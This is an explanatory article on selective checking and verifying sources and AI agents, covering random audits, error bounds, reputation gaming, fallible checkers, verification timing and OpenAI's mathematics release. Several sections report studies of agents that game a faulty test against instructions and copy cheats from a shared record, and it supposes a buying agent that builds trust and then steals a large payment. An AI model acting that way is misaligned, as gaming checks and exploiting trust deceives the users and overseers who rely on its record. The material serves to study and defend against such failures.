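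A randomized trial can recover part of what is missing. Suppose 1,000 applicants go at random to officers with AI advice and 1,000 to officers without it. In the first group, 45 borrowers default, compared with 60 in the second. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan, so the advised officers must have turned away about 15 more of them, even if nobody knows the total. But D'Amour explains that the trial gives only a range for a system that would decide alone, because nobody made the loans that the system would have approved and the officers refused.

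*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases most defendants, so the outcomes of most of that judge's cases are known. The algorithm picks more defendants to detain among those released until it is as strict as another judge, and the researchers compare its failure rate with that judge's. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar cases.

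Checks on an agent's actions have a similar gap. A reviewer can examine each change an agent proposes, but has nothing to examine when the agent forgets one. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) found that forgotten changes were the most common error for every agent it tested. To catch them, a reviewer has to compare the finished work with a list of what the task required.

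### Random audits

The best remedy for selective checking is to check some items regardless of what the agent decided about them. If people checked 92 of the 920 unflagged items at random, they would find about four bad ones and estimate 40 misses in all. That estimate is rough, since four in 92 is consistent with anything from 11 to 99 misses, or a catch rate between 38% and 85%. An audit of only 20 items would find no misses about 41% of the time.

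Audits can focus on doubtful items, as long as every item has a known chance of selection. If people check one in ten items from a group, each miss they find counts as ten.

The US tax agency, the IRS, aims most audits at returns that are likely to be wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that it also selected about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. That number had been falling. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and they do, but without them the agency would learn mainly about the kinds of evasion it already looks for.

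Some audits would be unethical. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient not to recover, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts to judge what would have happened in such cases. Their answers are informed guesses, so the study evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes.

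### The source nobody consults again

Users also check selectively when they stop consulting a source. Suppose a user tries each new source on three questions and drops it unless it gets at least two right. A source that is right 80% of the time will fail this test about 10% of the time, and the user then gets no more evidence about it. A source that is right only half the time has a 50% chance of passing, but the user keeps consulting it and eventually notices that it is unreliable. Undeserved bad ratings therefore last longer than undeserved good ones.

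People seem to judge strangers from one-sided evidence, because they find out whether someone is trustworthy only after trusting them. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game for money. They greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy. Participants who learned the truth about everyone, even the people they hadn't trusted, became less cynical than those who learned it only about the people they had trusted. A user can get some of the same benefit by occasionally giving a question to a source they have stopped relying on.

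### Uneven coverage in OpenAI's mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing an internal model's solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 open mathematics problems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

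All three withdrawals were of manuscripts without Lean code, but that is weak evidence in Lean's favor. Lean code covered 45% of the manuscripts, so a single error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without it. The Lean proofs can be trusted because Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow.

Lean checks only the theorem written in the code, so someone still has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that differs from the paper's. For around 38 of the 290 theorems released with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but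 its Lean code proves only a corollary. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes formalizations of "many of the proofs", with others to follow, so OpenAI had not promised that the code would cover every result.

Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, so it is the obvious thing for people to check, but the effort varies widely. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the statement of a new result on the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines. Xena describes another company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements in OpenAI's release with the papers.

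The release was also selective in another way. OpenAI disclosed that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 reported successes are about 9% of its attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers could not tell from the manuscripts how often the model fails.

### Failures too rare to appear

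Even a random sample with perfect checks can miss a rare failure. Suppose 300 checks find no error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

If 300 checks find no errors, an error rate much above 1% is implausible, but a rate of about 1% is still possible at the usual 95% confidence level. This follows from the *rule of three*, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n after n checks without an error. A source that answers 10,000 questions a month could pass all 300 checks and still make about 100 mistakes a month. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks without an error.

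*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to side effects of treatments and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the checkers notice only half of all mistakes, the limit after 300 clean checks doubles from 1% to 2%.

The rule also depends on later questions resembling the checked ones. Suppose a source always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 0.5% of all requests. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. A single test of that kind of request would reveal the failure, so users should write extra tests for rare situations in which a mistake would be serious. For situations they can't foresee, they can limit the damage one wrong answer can do, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments.

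### When the source or its setting changes

A long record can hide a sudden decline. Suppose a source got 950 of 1,000 answers right before an update, and the updated version gets only 80% right. After 100 more answers, its overall accuracy would still be about 93.6%.

Starting a new record at the update solves this, but the user then has few answers to go on. The user can instead let old answers fade, for example by giving each answer 2% less weight than the one after it. After 100 answers from the new version, this estimate would drop to about 82%. But the record would never become more precise than one based on about 100 equally weighted answers, even if the source stayed the same for years. When a provider may change a model without notice, regularly repeating a small anchor set can reveal the change sooner.

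The same version of an agent can also behave differently in a new setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents of the same model worked in teams and could see that the test system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% did. Checking these agents only one at a time would not have shown how often they cheat in teams. Vaid recommends also testing agents while they can see each other's graded work.

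### Sources that exploit the record

A source that profits from a good reputation can choose when to exploit it. Suppose a buying agent makes 200 honest purchases of $10 each. With a uniform prior, its estimated reliability is 201/202, or 99.5%. A user then gives it $5,000 for one large purchase, and it keeps the money. The record was accurate, but it covered only $2,000 of purchases, each too small to give the agent much reason to steal.

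Weighting the record by value helps, because $2,000 of honest dealing is weak evidence about a $5,000 purchase. Keeping the amount at stake below what the agent would lose if caught is safer still. If its future business is worth $1,000, the agent would lose money overall by stealing $500 but gain by stealing $5,000. An agent that plans to leave has no future business to lose, so the user might also hold a deposit from the agent until the purchase arrives.

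A source with a bad record can return under a new name, which computer scientists call *whitewashing*. If users expect newcomers to be right 80% of the time, and give that expectation the weight of ten answers, a source that was right on 12 of 20 questions has an estimate of

(8 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 67%.

An agent whose rating has fallen below 80% can get back to 80% by opening a new account. Lower starting ratings remove the incentive to do this but penalize honest newcomers. Tying accounts to an identity that is hard to replace avoids that penalty, although it is harder to do for programs, which anyone can copy.

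In a *Sybil attack*, one person controls many accounts. The accounts can corrupt any rating based on agreement by agreeing with each other. They can also create a false track record. With 1,024 accounts, someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit every possible sequence of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. One account will get all ten right, for an estimated reliability of 92%. The user can expose the false record by counting only questions asked after they singled out the account.

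Weights based on outcomes give some protection against crowds of fake accounts. If each source's weight is halved after every mistake and the best of three sources makes ten mistakes, the weighted vote makes at most 27. Adding 2,997 fake accounts raises this limit only to 51, however the accounts behave. But the limit applies to the number of mistakes, regardless of the harm they do, so fake accounts can still answer well on small questions and save their errors for a high-stakes one.

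### When the checker is wrong

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent counts them as correct answers, as with language models that serve as the answer key. Vaid's faulty test did more damage because it rejected correct code and accepted cheats, so a record built from its results would have ranked cheating agents above honest ones.

Medical reference tests are fallible too. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a cadaver study in which 12-sample biopsies found only 36% to 53% of prostate cancers, depending on where the samples came from, though they found 80% of clinically significant cancers.

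Sometimes the answer being checked affects which standard it is checked against. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and doctors used a different standard for the other 74. If that standard is less sensitive, some scans that missed a clot are counted as correct.

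Agents that check their own work may test too little of it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) distinguishes checks that expose an error from checks that merely support a pass. A narrow check that succeeds counts as support for a pass, even if it leaves most of the task untested.

What a checker looks for affects what it misses. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* compared ACCORD, which looks for confirmation that an action is right, with BLACKSWAN, which first writes down how the action could be wrong and then tests those possibilities. No check covered the application containing the fault in 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, versus 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's.

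The user can find out how much a checker misses by planting known mistakes among the items it checks. This doesn't show how well the checker catches kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant, so a second checker that works differently is also valuable.

### When the check comes

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a whole plan before an agent acts, checks on each action as it comes up, and checks after the task is finished. The last kind can use the most evidence but comes too late to prevent harm. When agents reuse each other's answers, correcting a mistake found this late also means undoing whatever other agents did with it.

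Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied whether the timing of a fixed number of checks matters. The manuscript, dated 23 September, describes a shared record of 16 entries that should all give the same answer, but 14 are wrong at first. In each ordinary update, a model reads three random entries and overwrites a random entry with the answer it picks as most plausible. A check overwrites a random entry with the correct answer.

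In theory, a model that always follows the majority of the three reports writes a wrong answer with probability

3x² − 2x³,

where x is the share of entries that are wrong. With 14 of 16 wrong, this is 96%, more than the current 87.5%, so the error reinforces itself. Once fewer than half the entries are wrong, the updates tend to repair the record instead.

It takes nine checks in a row to bring the average number of wrong entries below eight. Recovery from there still depends on chance, so nine checks lead to full recovery only 52% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 23 checks. The number is this high largely because the same entries get checked repeatedly, since 16 checks of 16 different entries would correct everything. A system that can copy one verified answer into every entry needs only one check.

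Gupta then ran two small 2025 models, each through 18 trials per schedule, with 12 checks among 128 updates. The table shows the average share of entries that were wrong at the end:

| Timing of the 12 checks | Theory, pure majority-following | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 29.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Spread evenly | 69.2% | 59.7% | 42.4% |
| All at the end | 45.8% | 45.5% | 30.6% |

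In theory, spreading the checks does badly because checks must make up more than one in nine updates to overcome the majority's pull, and 12 in 128 is about one in eleven. GPT-4.1 mini nearly always followed the majority, and its results matched the predicted order. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority less reliably, and its worst average came from early checks.

These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that any schedule is better. Gupta compared early and late checks with spread checks for each model, and all four confidence intervals included zero after adjustment for multiple comparisons. For GPT-4.1 mini, early checks had a 26-point advantage over spread checks, but the interval ran from a 54-point advantage to a 3.5-point disadvantage.

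The share of wrong entries at the end of the run also makes late checks look better than they are, because they happen just before the measurement. Averaged over the whole run, 95% of GPT-4.1 mini's entries were wrong with late checks and 40% with early ones. This average matters more than the final share to someone who uses the record throughout the run.

Late corrections can also overshoot. Suppose a group's estimate is 10 points too high, and in each round a verifier subtracts 70% of the error from two rounds earlier. The verifier keeps subtracting after the error has gone, so the estimate falls to 13 points too low, then rises to nearly 16 points too high, and the swings keep growing. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proves that corrections above about 62% are unstable in a simple linear model like this one with a two-round delay; longer delays require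 smaller corrections.

It is unclear whether language models behave this way on factual questions. In an exploratory analysis of number-estimation tasks, Itkin found larger swings with longer delays in five of six models. A separate experiment with 400 factual questions was inconclusive, partly because the models often declined to answer.

### When other agents copy a rejected cheat

A check can also catch a mistake too late for the agents that have already seen it. Vaid tested this with an AI reviewer that read the agents' code before deciding whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the shared record, where nearly all were labeled as rejected, 59 (34%) then cheated. That is well below the 94% that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but far above the 7% that cheated when working alone.

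Correcting the record afterwards had less effect. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, and adding a line that said an audit had reversed the decision lowered this only to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and also that they learn a method from the record. The second explanation fits the fact that agents copied rejected cheats too, because in these problems the cheat was the only code that passed the faulty test.

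Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before any cheat had been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so much of the effect seems to come from keeping the old conversation. Restarting agents after an incident may therefore help, and so may removing rejected code from the shared record instead of just labeling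 it.

It is uncertain how far these results extend, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time.
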